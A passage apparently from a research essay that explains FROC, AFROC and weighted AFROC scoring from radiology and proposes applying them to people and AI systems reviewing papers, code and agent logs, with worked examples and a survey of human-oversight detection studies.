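| Diseased 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Diseased 3 | 1 | none |
| Diseased 4 | unmarked | 4 |
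| Clean 1 | – | 3, 1 |
| Clean 2 | – | 2 |
| Clean 3 | – | none |
| Clean 4 | – | none |

On the fourth diseased image, the reader has missed the lesion and is sure that a harmless spot is one. The FROC curve goes through these points:

| Ratings that count as marks | Lesions located | False marks per case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 only | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
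| 1 to 4 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The vertical axis stops at 1 because nobody can find more lesions than there are, but the horizontal axis has no upper limit because a reader can put any number of false marks on one image. For example, 35 false marks on 21 cases is an average of 1.67 per case.

We also can't tell how the curve would continue if the reader became less cautious. Researchers can count the lesions the reader left unmarked, because they know where the lesions are, but they have no record of the harmless spots the reader considered and decided not to mark. They could ask the reader for more marks, but they can't work out from the existing ones how many of the new marks would be false.

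An ordinary ROC curve always ends at the top right corner, where the reader flags everything, but an FROC curve has no such corner. Readers run out of places that look even slightly suspicious, and most FROC curves stop before they reach 1 on the vertical axis. Chakraborty used to think that readers would fill the image with false marks if their criterion dropped far enough, but he changed his mind after seeing real data.

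### Why the area under the FROC curve misleads

In *Empirical plots from FROC data*, Chakraborty argues against using the area under the FROC curve to measure performance, because it can reward false marks. The area for the reader above is 0.27. If that reader added one more false mark, rated 1, to each of the eight images, they would find no more lesions, but the curve would extend to 1.625 false marks per case and the area would rise to 0.89. The curve for a reader who finds every lesion and makes no false marks is a vertical line, so its area is 0.

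Chakraborty also gives an example in which four real readers used five imaging methods, for 20 combinations. The combination with the smallest FROC area, 0.10, had a whole-case AUC of 0.87. The one with the largest, 0.48, had a lower AUC of 0.82. Across all 20, the FROC area was almost unrelated to the whole-case AUC (R² = 0.03), whereas the area under the AFROC curve, described below, followed it closely (R² = 0.73).

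That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the AFROC curve has the same horizontal axis as the ordinary ROC curve, so the two areas are bound to be related. It's also odd to judge location methods by how well they agree with a score that ignores location. The example of the invented reader is a better argument, because a sensible measure shouldn't improve when someone adds eight worthless marks.

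People who test detection software still use FROC curves. They usually report the share of lesions found at a fixed number of false marks per image, or average that share over several such numbers, rather than measuring the whole area under the curve. *Dataset and Benchmark for Enhancing Critical Retained Foreign Object Detection* (2025) scores software this way. Adding worthless marks at the end of the curve doesn't improve these scores.

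The figures are also easy to understand. A hospital that reads "finds 80% of lesions with one false mark per scan" can tell how much extra checking to expect. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations from 73 experts, accepts that FROC scores are easier to interpret clinically than some alternatives. However, researchers can get different scores from the same curve, because they have no standard numbers of false marks at which to read it.

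Scoring at fixed false-mark rates suits software better than people. At the University of Pittsburgh, radiologists marked only about a tenth of screening mammograms, usually just once. Their curves would end at roughly 0.1 false marks per case, so they would have no values at 0.5 or 1. Researchers could extend each curve as a flat line, but that assumes further marks would find no more lesions. Or they could stop at a rate that every reader reaches, but that would discard most of the marks from less cautious readers.

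### Comparing lesions with clean cases

The alternative FROC curve, or AFROC curve, solves the problem by changing the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is still the share of lesions the reader locates, but the horizontal axis is now the share of clean cases with at least one mark at or above the cutoff. A clean case with five false marks counts the same as a clean case with a single false mark, so the axis stops at 1. Researchers join the last point to the top right corner with a straight line, as they do for an ordinary ROC curve.

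The area under the AFROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen lesion has a higher rating than the highest-rated false mark on a randomly chosen clean case. A tie counts as half, and "unmarked" ranks below every rating:

**AFROC area = (pairs in which the lesion is rated higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs**

The invented reader rated three lesions 4, 3 and 1, and left one unmarked. The highest false marks on the clean cases were 3, 2, none and none. That gives 16 pairs:

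| Lesion | Against 3 | Against 2 | Against none | Against none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Rated 3 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Rated 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unmarked | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

The area is 10.5/16, or 0.66. To get the ordinary AUC from the same data, we'd give each case the rating of its highest mark, wherever that mark is. The fourth diseased case would then get a 4 for the mark on its harmless spot and rank higher in all four of its comparisons. That change alone would raise the total to 13.5 and the AUC to 0.84.

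The AFROC area also falls, as it should, when the eight worthless marks are added. It drops from 0.66 to 0.53 because every clean case now has a mark. If the reader had found the same three lesions without making any false marks, the area would have been 0.88.

Guessing gives an AFROC area near 0, not 0.5, because a reader who marks places at random puts false marks on clean cases and rarely hits a lesion. A reader who marks nothing gets exactly 0.5, because every pair is a tie. Chakraborty defends that score with the example of an expert who correctly sees nothing suspicious in the clean cases and can't see some extremely faint lesions in the others. The expert deserves some credit for leaving the clean cases alone. But a reader who never opened the images would also get 0.5. The invented reader scored only 0.53 with the extra marks, despite finding three of the four lesions. So it's worth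 reporting how many lesions the reader found and how many clean cases they marked, as well as the area.

Of a reader's false marks, the AFROC area counts only the highest-rated one on each clean case, and it ignores those on diseased cases. *A Comprehensive Review of Performance Metrics for Computer-Aided Detection Systems* explains this by the curve's purpose, which is to show how well a system avoids unnecessary reading of clean scans. But if each false mark leads to a separate biopsy, the number of false marks matters, and researchers should report it too.

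A variant called AFROC1 uses the highest-rated false mark on every case, diseased or clean. For the invented reader, the false mark rated 4 now counts against them, and the area is 20/32, or 0.63. AFROC1 is useful when a study has few or no clean cases. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of abnormalities outside the colon on CT scans, used AFROC1 for detection because very few of its cases were normal.

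Published studies often report a "JAFROC" score, which is usually the AFROC area. The J stands for "jackknife", a way of estimating uncertainty by leaving out one case at a time and recalculating the area.

### Cases with many lesions

The AFROC area gives every lesion equal weight, so a patient with many lesions can dominate the result. Suppose a study has two diseased cases, one with nine lesions and one with a single lesion. A reader finds all nine, misses the single one and makes no false marks. The AFROC area is (9 + ½)/10, or 0.95, although the reader missed the disease in one of the two patients. Chakraborty realised how serious this was when a researcher asked him about bone scans, which can show from a few lesions to a hundred.

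The weighted AFROC, or wAFROC, gives every diseased case a total weight of 1 and divides it among the lesions in that case. Each of the nine lesions now gets a ninth, and the area is (1 + ½)/2, or 0.75. In symbols, with K₁ clean cases and K₂ diseased ones,

**wAFROC area = [1/(K₁K₂)] × Σ W × ψ**

The sum runs over every pairing of a lesion with a clean case. W is the lesion's weight, and ψ is 1 if the lesion has the higher rating, ½ if the ratings are tied, and 0 otherwise. If every diseased case has one lesion, the result equals the ordinary AFROC area.

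If one lesion is much more dangerous than another in the same patient, researchers can give it more of the weight. They should choose the weights before they see the results, so that they can't pick weights that favour the reader or machine they prefer. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, which compared people reading chest X-rays with and without software, divided the weight equally among the lesions in each case.

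Chakraborty recommends the wAFROC area when a study has similar numbers of clean and diseased cases, and the weighted version of AFROC1 when it has far fewer clean ones.

### Finding and judging

A reader can miss a lesion by never noticing it, or by noticing it and deciding that it's harmless. Chakraborty's *The radiological search model (RSM)* separates these two failures, which the scores above don't distinguish. It's based on an older account in which radiologists take in the whole image with peripheral vision and then look directly at whatever seems suspicious.

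In the model, the reader first picks out candidates. They notice each lesion with probability ν, and an average of λ harmless spots per case. (The number of harmless spots varies from case to case according to a Poisson distribution, so some cases have none.) The reader then judges each candidate. As in ordinary signal detection theory, the evidence forms two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless spots and on μ for lesions. The reader marks any candidate whose evidence is above a criterion, ζ. This gives

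lesions located = ν × Φ(μ − ζ)

false marks per case = λ × Φ(−ζ)

These are the formulas for the hit rate and false alarm rate from the first section, multiplied by ν and λ, with μ in place of d′. Here are two invented readers:

| | Good finder | Good judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions noticed (ν) | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Harmless spots noticed per case (λ) | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Separation of the evidence (μ) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
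| Criterion (ζ) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Lesions located | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| False marks per case | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The two readers have almost identical results but would need different help to improve. The good finder notices nearly every lesion but then dismisses more than a third of them. The good judge overlooks 40% of all lesions but reports nearly every one they notice. If both became willing to mark anything remotely suspicious, the good finder would locate 95% of the lesions, with one false mark per case. The good judge would locate 60%, and changing their criterion further would not help them locate more.

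Searching well also means passing over harmless places, so Chakraborty rejects the common claim that detection software is perfect at search because it examines every part of the image. Software that treats hundreds of ordinary spots as candidates has a very large λ, and leaves the judging stage to tell all of those spots from real problems.

The model can also explain why ordinary ROC curves are often asymmetric. Like the reviewer who skips pages, a reader who doesn't notice a lesion rates the case as if it were clean. Diseased cases therefore get a mixture of high and low ratings, even though the evidence varies as much for lesions as for other suspicious spots.

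The two stages aren't fully independent. As lesions become more obvious (higher μ), the reader notices more of them (higher ν) and fewer harmless spots (lower λ). Similarly, nobody mistakes anything else for the sun on a clear day, but someone looking for a faint star will have many false sightings. Chakraborty represents this relationship with the equations ν = 1 − e^(−μa) and λ = b/μ, where a and b describe the reader. He calls this a simple model, and other equations could have the same general shape.

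Measuring the two skills directly is hard. Researchers could use eye-tracking to record which places a radiologist looks at closely, then show the radiologist pairs of those places and ask which is the lesion. The share of correct choices would give μ. Chakraborty says he found such a study difficult to carry out. The pairs have to come from the radiologist's own eye movements, and radiologists remember lesions they've already found, so each lesion can appear only once.

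### How much does location help?

Using locations should make it easier to detect a real difference between two groups of readers or two imaging methods. Statisticians call the chance of detecting such a difference the "power" of a study. In simulations, the gain is large. Chakraborty (2002), in *Comparison of free-response and ROC analyses in modality comparison studies*, simulated studies with five readers and 200 cases, half of which had one lesion. He compared simulated studies in which there was a real difference with ones in which there was none. The AFROC method separated the two sets of results 1.6 times as widely as whole-case scoring did. If this separation grows with the square root of the number of cases, whole-case scoring would need about two and a half times as many cases to catch up. (That is optimistic about whole-case scoring, because extra cases don't reduce the differences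 between readers.)

*Investigation of methods for analyzing location specific observer performance data* (2008) simulated both human readers and detection software. In one comparison, statistical power was 24% with whole-case scoring and 41% with JAFROC. For software that made up to 10 false marks per image, the most powerful measure was the area under the FROC curve up to a limit that both systems had reached. For human readers, JAFROC did better than this partial area, even though it uses fewer of the marks. This is partly because JAFROC gives credit for clean images that the reader leaves unmarked. The study supports software testers' preference for FROC curves, if they choose the limit carefully.

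The 2008 simulations generated their marks from a search model, so they show how much location helps if readers behave as that model says. Real readers may gain less. Lewis and colleagues' figures allow a rough check, because some of their radiologists worked for Australia's breast screening programme and others didn't. These are the averages for readings at workshops:

| | Screening radiologists | Other radiologists | Difference |
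|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer cases flagged | 0.845 | 0.735 | 0.110 |
| Lesions located | 0.777 | 0.592 | 0.185 |
| Clean cases flagged | 0.200 | 0.267 | −0.067 |
| Whole-case AUC | 0.867 | 0.779 | 0.088 |
| JAFROC score | 0.785 | 0.626 | 0.159 |

The gap between the groups was nearly twice as large on the JAFROC score as on the whole-case AUC, but JAFROC scores also varied more within each group. Measured in standard deviations, the groups were about 1.3 apart on JAFROC and 1.1 apart on the AUC, so a study using whole-case scoring would need about a third more readings to have the same statistical power. When radiologists did the test at their own workplaces, the groups were about 0.2 standard deviations apart on both measures, so scoring location gave no advantage.

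The raw gap is larger partly because the scale is wider. Chakraborty points out that the wAFROC area can range from 0 to 1, whereas the ordinary AUC of any reader with some ability lies between 0.5 and 1, and he compares this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. A wider scale stretches the random variation along with the real difference, so it adds no statistical power. The gain in power has to come from removing lucky hits, where a reader flags the right case for the wrong reason, so it should be largest when these are common.

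### Satisfaction of search

Finding one abnormality can make a reader more likely to miss another in the same case. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that readers stop looking because they feel satisfied once they've found something. Whole-case scoring hides the effect, because the case counts as a hit if the reader flags it for any reason.

To test for it, researchers show readers the same images with and without an extra abnormality, and compare how well they detect the original one. Kevin Berbaum and colleagues did this in 1990 by adding simulated nodules to chest X-rays. Radiologists became worse at detecting the abnormalities that were already there. Comparing patients who have one lesion with patients who have several would be unfair because their lesions may differ in size and visibility.

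A later experiment by Berbaum's team points to a change in criterion, rather than to readers giving up early as the name suggests. In 2015, they had 20 radiologists read 64 chest images twice, once with an added nodule and once without. The nodule made the radiologists more reluctant to report other abnormalities, but it didn't reduce their ability to tell images with those abnormalities from images without them. They also spent about as long on each image with the nodule as without it. When the researchers reanalysed their early studies, they found the same reluctance, along with a real loss of ability. They couldn't explain why the later experiment showed no such loss. As with the vigilance decrement, separating the two explanations requires counting false marks as well as catches.

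Satisfaction of search also complicates the scores. The search model assumes that a reader notices each lesion independently of the others, which isn't quite right if finding one affects the search for the next. If the effect is strong, readers will score lower on a test with five lesions in each case than on a test with one, even if the lesions are equally hard to see. Weighting stops a case with many lesions from dominating the average, but it doesn't correct for this effect, because it can't show how the reader would have done if each lesion had been alone.

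## How can those methods be applied to documents, code and records of agent actions?

Before researchers can apply radiologists' scoring methods to text or agent logs, they have to decide what counts as one error, which of the reviewers' flags match it, and what to do with flags that match nothing in the answer key. These decisions are fairly easy for X-rays, where a lesion is a visible spot in a fixed place. They're harder for a wrong figure that is carried into three later calculations, or a test that an agent never ran.

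Scoring agent logs with the wAFROC area is a proposal, not established practice. Research on agent logs has mostly covered a narrower task, identifying which step caused an agent to fail. This tests whether someone can locate an error they already know is there, not whether they would have noticed it without being told. Because the test includes no clean logs, it can't be used to measure a false alarm rate.

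### Claims, lines, steps or whole tasks

Suppose a report has 40 correct claims spread over 400 correct lines. A reviewer catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags one line in each of ten correct claims.

| Unit | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 10/40 = 25% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Line | 10/400 = 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.7 |

Counting each line as a separate trial makes the same reviewer look twice as able to detect errors and much more cautious about flagging them. In code, even blank lines and closing brackets would count as correct rejections.

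A false alarm rate makes sense if reviewers must give a verdict on every unit, for example by marking each of 40 listed claims "right" or "wrong". If they read freely and comment where they like, false marks per case is the better measure, because it doesn't depend on how the text is divided into units. *Empirical plots from FROC data* warns against estimating the number of possible false marks on a medical image by dividing the image's area by the area of a lesion, because radiologists don't pay equal attention to every part of an image. The same problem arises with text, since reviewers don't read every line with equal attention.

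Comparing false marks per case is fair only if the cases are of similar length. Ten false marks are much worse in a 20-step log than in a 150-step one. Dividing by the number of steps only partly helps, because one system may record every click as a step while another records a whole plan as one step.

The largest possible unit is the whole task, and people agree well when judging it. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators gave the same verdict on whether an agent had fully completed its task in 89% to 99% of logs, depending on the agent. But reviewers are also more likely to score a hit by luck when units are large. *Method and System for Image Analysis to Detect Cancer* (2019) describes counting mammography hits per patient, per breast or per image. The per-patient count is the most generous, because finding one lesion in one of the patient's images is enough for a hit.

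In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), a language model reviewed logs from teams of AI agents. It correctly identified the agent responsible for a failure in 60% of logs, but the responsible step in only 7%. The logs had an average of 5.7 agents each, so a random guess would pick the right agent about one time in six.

### What counts as finding an error?

A mark in the right place is usually enough to count as a detection on an X-ray, but not in text. A reviewer might highlight a line of code that divides by the wrong number, but complain only about a variable's name. A comment in a different place can also be correct, because some errors involve more than one part of the text. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted one such error by changing "14" galaxies to "140" in a paper's abstract and leaving the 14 in the main text. A comment on either number could identify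 the contradiction.

I would therefore require a correct description of the error, and use its location mainly to work out which error a vague comment refers to. Studies can also score the two separately, as *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) does when it checks whether an AI system names the right step and whether its explanation matches the annotators'. In *Fine-MFA* (2026), annotators record where an error began, what kind it was, the evidence for it and how it spread. Their categories distinguish an agent that misreads a value from one that reads it correctly but assigns it to the wrong thing.

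Asking reviewers to describe the errors they find may change how readily they flag something. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six AI reviewers judged whether programs were correct. They rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% under the fullest prompt. The share of defective programs they accepted barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%. People may not react the same way, but a study shouldn't compare a group that had to explain its flags with one that didn't.

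Someone also has to decide whether each comment matches an error in the key. Litvak had a language model do this and spot-checked a few of its decisions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* used a panel of three models, and one of the researchers also judged the matches for one paper without seeing the panel's verdicts. They agreed on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, only the panel gave credit, so the detection rate was 34.8% by the panel's decisions and 31.1% by the researcher's. A lenient matching rule raises every reviewer's hit rate, and probably helps reviewers who write many vague comments the most.

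For agent logs, some studies count an answer as correct if it is within a few steps of the error. But even the next step may have nothing to do with the error. A fixed tolerance is also more lenient on shorter logs. Five steps either way covers up to 11 steps, which is half of a 22-step log but only 7% of a 156-step one.

### Errors that spread

Imaging scores treat each lesion as a separate target, but one early mistake by an agent can corrupt many later steps. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that mistook nightly prices for the cost of a two-night stay. Later steps repeated the wrong total, and a correction elsewhere in the budget did not fix it.

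Whether reviewers should get credit for flagging a consequence of an error depends on their job. Objecting to the hotel total in the final budget is enough if they only need to stop a bad plan from being accepted. To repair the agent, they also need to find where the mistake began.

When one mistake affects a chain of steps, I suggest treating the whole chain as one error. Reviewers would get credit for detecting it if they flagged any step in the chain and described the problem. The description is needed because a reviewer flagging steps at random could easily hit a mistake that affects 40 of 60 steps. Researchers would separately record whether the reviewer traced the problem to its origin. Further flags on the same chain would count as neither extra hits nor false marks, as with repeated marks on the same lesion.

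*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) groups errors in a similar way, by the instruction or fact they contradict. In its 50 failed logs, annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per log, but counted only one per log as the critical error, the one that caused the failure. The agents later repaired 62% of the others, while 31% persisted to the end and 7% remained but did no harm. A key should include these other errors too, because otherwise a reviewer who flagged one would be scored as having made a false mark, even though the error was real.

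### Do people agree on the decisive step?

Agreement on which step caused a failure ranges from excellent to poor. Most of this research builds on a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now imagine correcting the mistake at step t, keeping everything before it and adjusting what follows. Then

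**step t is decisive if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0**

If several steps qualify, the earliest counts.

Other researchers choose the decisive error differently. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. Under the earliest-step rule, the invention is decisive. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, choose the failed check because the team could still have recovered until then. *Failure as a Process* (2026) marks three points instead of one. In its example, the agent makes the decisive error at step 4, can no longer recover after step 7, and shows the first visible sign of trouble at step 14.

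The table shows how well annotators agreed before they discussed their answers. Kappa and alpha are 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Annotators choosing among dozens of steps rarely agree by chance, so these values are roughly comparable with the percentage of answers that matched.

| Source | Logs | Average steps | Agreement on the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Tool use and conversations with users | 29 | kappa 0.91 |
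| Wang and colleagues | Coding, one failing test | 52 | kappa 0.78 |
| Qi and colleagues | Coding | 120 | kappa 0.67 |
| Chen and colleagues | Questions and coding | – | alpha 0.64 |
| *LongRCA Bench* | Five sources, including coding and travel planning | 156 | 40% of pairs |

Agreement seems to fall as logs get longer, although the tasks and rules also differ. Disagreements in *LongRCA Bench* were often large, with 38% of pairs choosing steps more than 20 apart. The kappa of 0.78 comes from unusually clear failures, because Wang and colleagues kept only 102 of 500 logs after removing those with ambiguous tasks, unfair tests or more than one failing test.

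Even an agreed answer may be doubtful. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, re-examined 29 logs from Zhang and Yin's dataset and judged the official answer uncertain in 14. Nine of those contained several attempts at the task, each with its own possible mistakes, and seven had no clear error at the official step. GPT-5 matched the official answer in 53% of the clear logs and 7% of the uncertain ones. A low score against this kind of answer key may therefore result as much from doubtful answers in the key as from the reviewer's mistakes.

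Rerunning the agent can test the answer key. Wang and colleagues corrected the chosen step in 30 logs and let the agent continue, and it succeeded every time. This shows that correcting that step is enough, but not that it's the only correction that would work. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) restarts agents many times from different points in a log to estimate where the decisive step lies. This produces a range of steps, which seems a fairer target than a single step when the evidence isn't enough to identify one.

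### Omissions

An omission has no location in the text for a reviewer to mark. In Litvak's study of ten psychology papers, the AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details (preregistration is a public plan made before the study) and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged either deletion.

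The result suggests that omissions are especially hard for AI reviewers to detect. It doesn't show how much harder, because Litvak doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so there's no hit rate to compare with the rate for altered text. The study also lacks data on false positives, which are especially important to measure for omissions because a reviewer can always ask for more detail, and one who requests twenty missing items in every paper will sometimes be right.

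The simplest way to handle omissions is to give reviewers a separate box for anything missing from the case, and to score these comments by their description alone. For an agent log, researchers could also accept a flag anywhere between the point where the agent should have acted and the end of the log. A checklist of required items would give reviewers a place to mark each omission, but researchers shouldn't provide one unless reviewers would have it in practice, because it also shows them where to look.

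A log can leave out information the reviewer needs. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of the logs in Zhang and Yin's dataset, because those logs show what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. If a reviewer misses an error because the log lacks this information, the miss isn't evidence of poor ability.

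### Real errors that the researchers missed

In the standard free-response method, described in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices* (2025), a mark that matches nothing in the answer key counts as a false positive. This works only if the key lists every error. A published paper may contain errors besides those planted for the test, and an agent can make mistakes along the way and still reach a correct result. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports errors in 36.9% of successful runs.

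In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Skepthical, an AI reviewer built by the same researchers, raised 106 flags on the 15 clean copies of astrophysics papers, and only about three were clearly false. Under the standard rule, all 106 would count as false marks, or 7.1 per paper instead of 0.2.

The researchers reached these verdicts by using code to check numerical flags, algebra software for mathematical ones, and panels of language models for the rest. They classed each flag as confirmed, false or ambiguous. The panels' verdicts are much less reliable than the matching of comments to planted errors. Correlations between judges' verdicts were at least 0.90 when they had a list of planted errors, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they had to decide whether a general criticism of a clean paper was valid. The human check covered only the matching.

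A study of human reviewers could have experts judge every flag that doesn't match a known error, without knowing who raised it. Flags they confirm shouldn't count as false marks, and the study should give results with the ambiguous flags counted first as real errors and then as false marks. I'd still keep the confirmed errors out of the main hit rate. They are known only because a reviewer caught them, and errors that everyone missed aren't counted, so including them would make reviewers look better than they are.

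### Scoring an agent log

Suppose a city asks an agent for the average electricity use of its schools in 2025. The agent must leave out schools that closed before the end of the year, and compare the total with the city's published figure. Here is an invented log, with the researchers' answer key:

| Step | What the agent did | Error in the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened a spreadsheet of 48 schools | – |
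| 2 | Removed three schools as closed, leaving 45 | – |
| 3 | Selected the column for 2024 | Wrong year |
| 4 | Added up the column: 9,000 MWh | (Wrong year continues) |
| 5 | Divided by 45: 200 MWh | (Wrong year continues) |
| 6 | Saved the results in a new file | – |
| 7 | Reported that 54 schools used an average of 200 MWh in 2025 | Wrong number of schools (wrong year continues) |
| 8 | Ended the task | Never compared the total with the published figure |

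Before anyone reviews the log, the researchers set the severity weights: 0.6 for the wrong year, 0.3 for the missing comparison and 0.1 for the wrong number of schools. A reviewer then makes five flags, rated from 1 (slightly suspicious) to 4 (certainly wrong):

| Flag | Rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5: the average uses 2024 data | 3 | Finds the wrong year |
| Step 7: the report presents 2024 data as 2025 data | 2 | Same error, so ignored |
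| Step 7: the number of schools doesn't match step 2 | 2 | Finds the wrong number |
| Step 2: one of the removed schools stayed open all year | 2 | Not in the key, but experts confirm it, so ignored |
| Step 6: the agent overwrote the original file | 3 | False mark |

The reviewer found two of the three errors, with a combined weight of 0.7. A reviewer who found the missing comparison and the wrong number of schools, but not the wrong year, would also have found two, but with a weighted score of only 0.4.

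The wAFROC area also requires clean logs. Suppose the reviewer read two, made one false mark rated 2 on the first and left the second unmarked. The table compares each error's rating with the highest false mark on each clean log:

| Error | Weight | Against the log marked 2 | Against the unmarked log | Weight × average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong year, rated 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0.600 |
| Missing comparison, unmarked | 0.3 | 0 | ½ | 0.075 |
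| Wrong number, rated 2 | 0.1 | ½ | 1 | 0.075 |

The area is 0.75. The false mark on step 6 isn't on a clean log, so it doesn't affect the area and needs reporting separately.

The scores depend heavily on the rule for errors that spread. If only a flag on step 3 counted as finding the wrong year, the reviewer's weighted share of errors found would drop from 0.7 to 0.1 and the area from 0.75 to 0.30. Both flags about the year would also count as false marks, although both are correct. Researchers therefore need to choose the rule before they see any reviews. A study that tests whether people would stop a bad result should accept flags on the later steps that an error affects.

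## What have studies of people checking AI output measured so far?

In recent experiments, people have caught about half of an AI system's errors and wrongly rejected up to a fifth of its correct output. Readers often have to work out these two rates from published tables, because some studies define a "hit" as catching the AI's mistake, while others define it as accepting its good advice or solving a puzzle. The catch rates are probably similar partly by coincidence, since the tasks range from diagnosing skin cancer to checking web searches.

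Two studies from 2024 came close to measuring both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. OpenAI tested whether an AI critic that comments on code could help people find bugs, and compared the real bugs in the critiques with the invented ones. This resembles the free-response method, which compares lesions found with false marks. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that people approved more wrong answers after a language model had been trained on human feedback. The approval rate for correct answers helps show whether the model's errors had become harder to spot or people had become more willing to approve any answer.

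### Oversight as a detection task

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose treating human oversight of AI as a signal detection task. They argue that oversight can't reliably reduce risk unless overseers reliably detect errors. Signal detection theory can help show whether overseers miss errors because of poor sensitivity or reluctance to report them.

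Features of the task, the AI system and the person are expected to affect sensitivity and response bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) mentions several things an organisation could change, including shift length, the explanations a system gives, and how overseers are selected and trained. Research on rare targets and on misinformation games suggests that some of these changes would mainly move the criterion.

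Langer, Baum and Schlicker count unfair outputs as errors too, which makes the signal harder to define. Suppose a bank's system approves the same share of loan applicants from two districts, although applicants from one district have higher incomes. An overseer who objects scores a hit if fairness means treating people with equal incomes equally, but raises a false alarm if fairness means equal approval rates. Researchers therefore have to choose a standard before they can score overseers. An overseer who consistently applies a different standard will appear to have poor sensitivity.

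The proposal also matters for regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether overseers know that people tend to trust AI too much, but Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that an organisation could pass it without having effective oversight. The auditor could instead test whether overseers detect bad outputs. This is more informative but expensive, and the results may not apply to other settings.

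### Experts checking an AI's scores

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) ran such a test in *EduPanel*, using an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos themselves on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. The analysis covered 26 of these planted errors and 80 correct scores. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that the researchers had planted errors.

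If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts flagged 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. That gives

d′ = z(0.44) − z(0.10) = −0.15 + 1.28 = 1.13

c = −½ [−0.15 − 1.28] = 0.72

A d′ of 1.13 implies an AUC of Φ(1.13/√2), or 0.79, which is close to the 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.80) that Dong and colleagues calculated from the full range of ratings. c depends more on how the researchers scored the ratings. An expert who chose 3, the middle of the scale, counts as having accepted the score, which makes the group look more reluctant to object.

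Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts flagged 29% of scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. With the same 10% false alarm rate, d′ rises from 0.7 to 1.4 across that range. A test with larger planted errors would therefore have made the same experts look considerably better at detecting them.

Some features of the experiment probably made detection easier than it would be in ordinary work. The experts had already scored each video, so they could compare the AI's score with their own. The researchers also left out planted errors that required outside knowledge to detect, which can be very hard to notice. In one biology video, the narrator placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct.

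The false alarm rate is also uncertain, because teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion. Before seeing the AI's scores, the experts agreed only moderately with one another. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's comments. If those comments led the researcher to accept a doubtful score, an expert's objection to it would have been counted as a false alarm even though it might have been right.

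The experts revised only 21% of their own scores in response to the AI when its score was a planted error, and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without changing their ratings. But an expert who thinks the AI's score is wrong has no reason to change their own. To learn whether reviewers act on their doubts, researchers would need to let them correct or block the AI's output.

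### Does a warning help?

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested whether telling people to be sceptical helps them deal with bad advice. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images into two categories. Some judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated, and others sorted geometric shapes. They did this once alone, and again on another day with advice from a mock AI. The accuracy of the advice started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

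All participants learned that the AI could make mistakes. One group also read that human intuition is a useful guide to possible errors and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The study's d′ measures how well people told the two kinds of image apart. It rose from 0.95 without the AI's advice to 1.83 with it. Someone could improve on this measure by copying the AI, without catching any of its errors.

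We can use the study's tables to calculate how well people detected the AI's errors. Contradicting wrong advice is a hit, and contradicting correct advice is a false alarm. The first column below shows how often people's unaided answers would have contradicted the advice they later received on the same images.

| | Answers without advice | Answers with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice contradicted | 67% | 55% |
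| Correct advice contradicted | 34% | 14% |
| d′ | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| c | 0.0 | 0.5 |

People became somewhat better at telling wrong advice from correct, perhaps partly through practice. But they also became more reluctant to contradict the AI, so they caught fewer of its errors than they would have by keeping their earlier answers. They still benefited overall, because most of the advice was correct.

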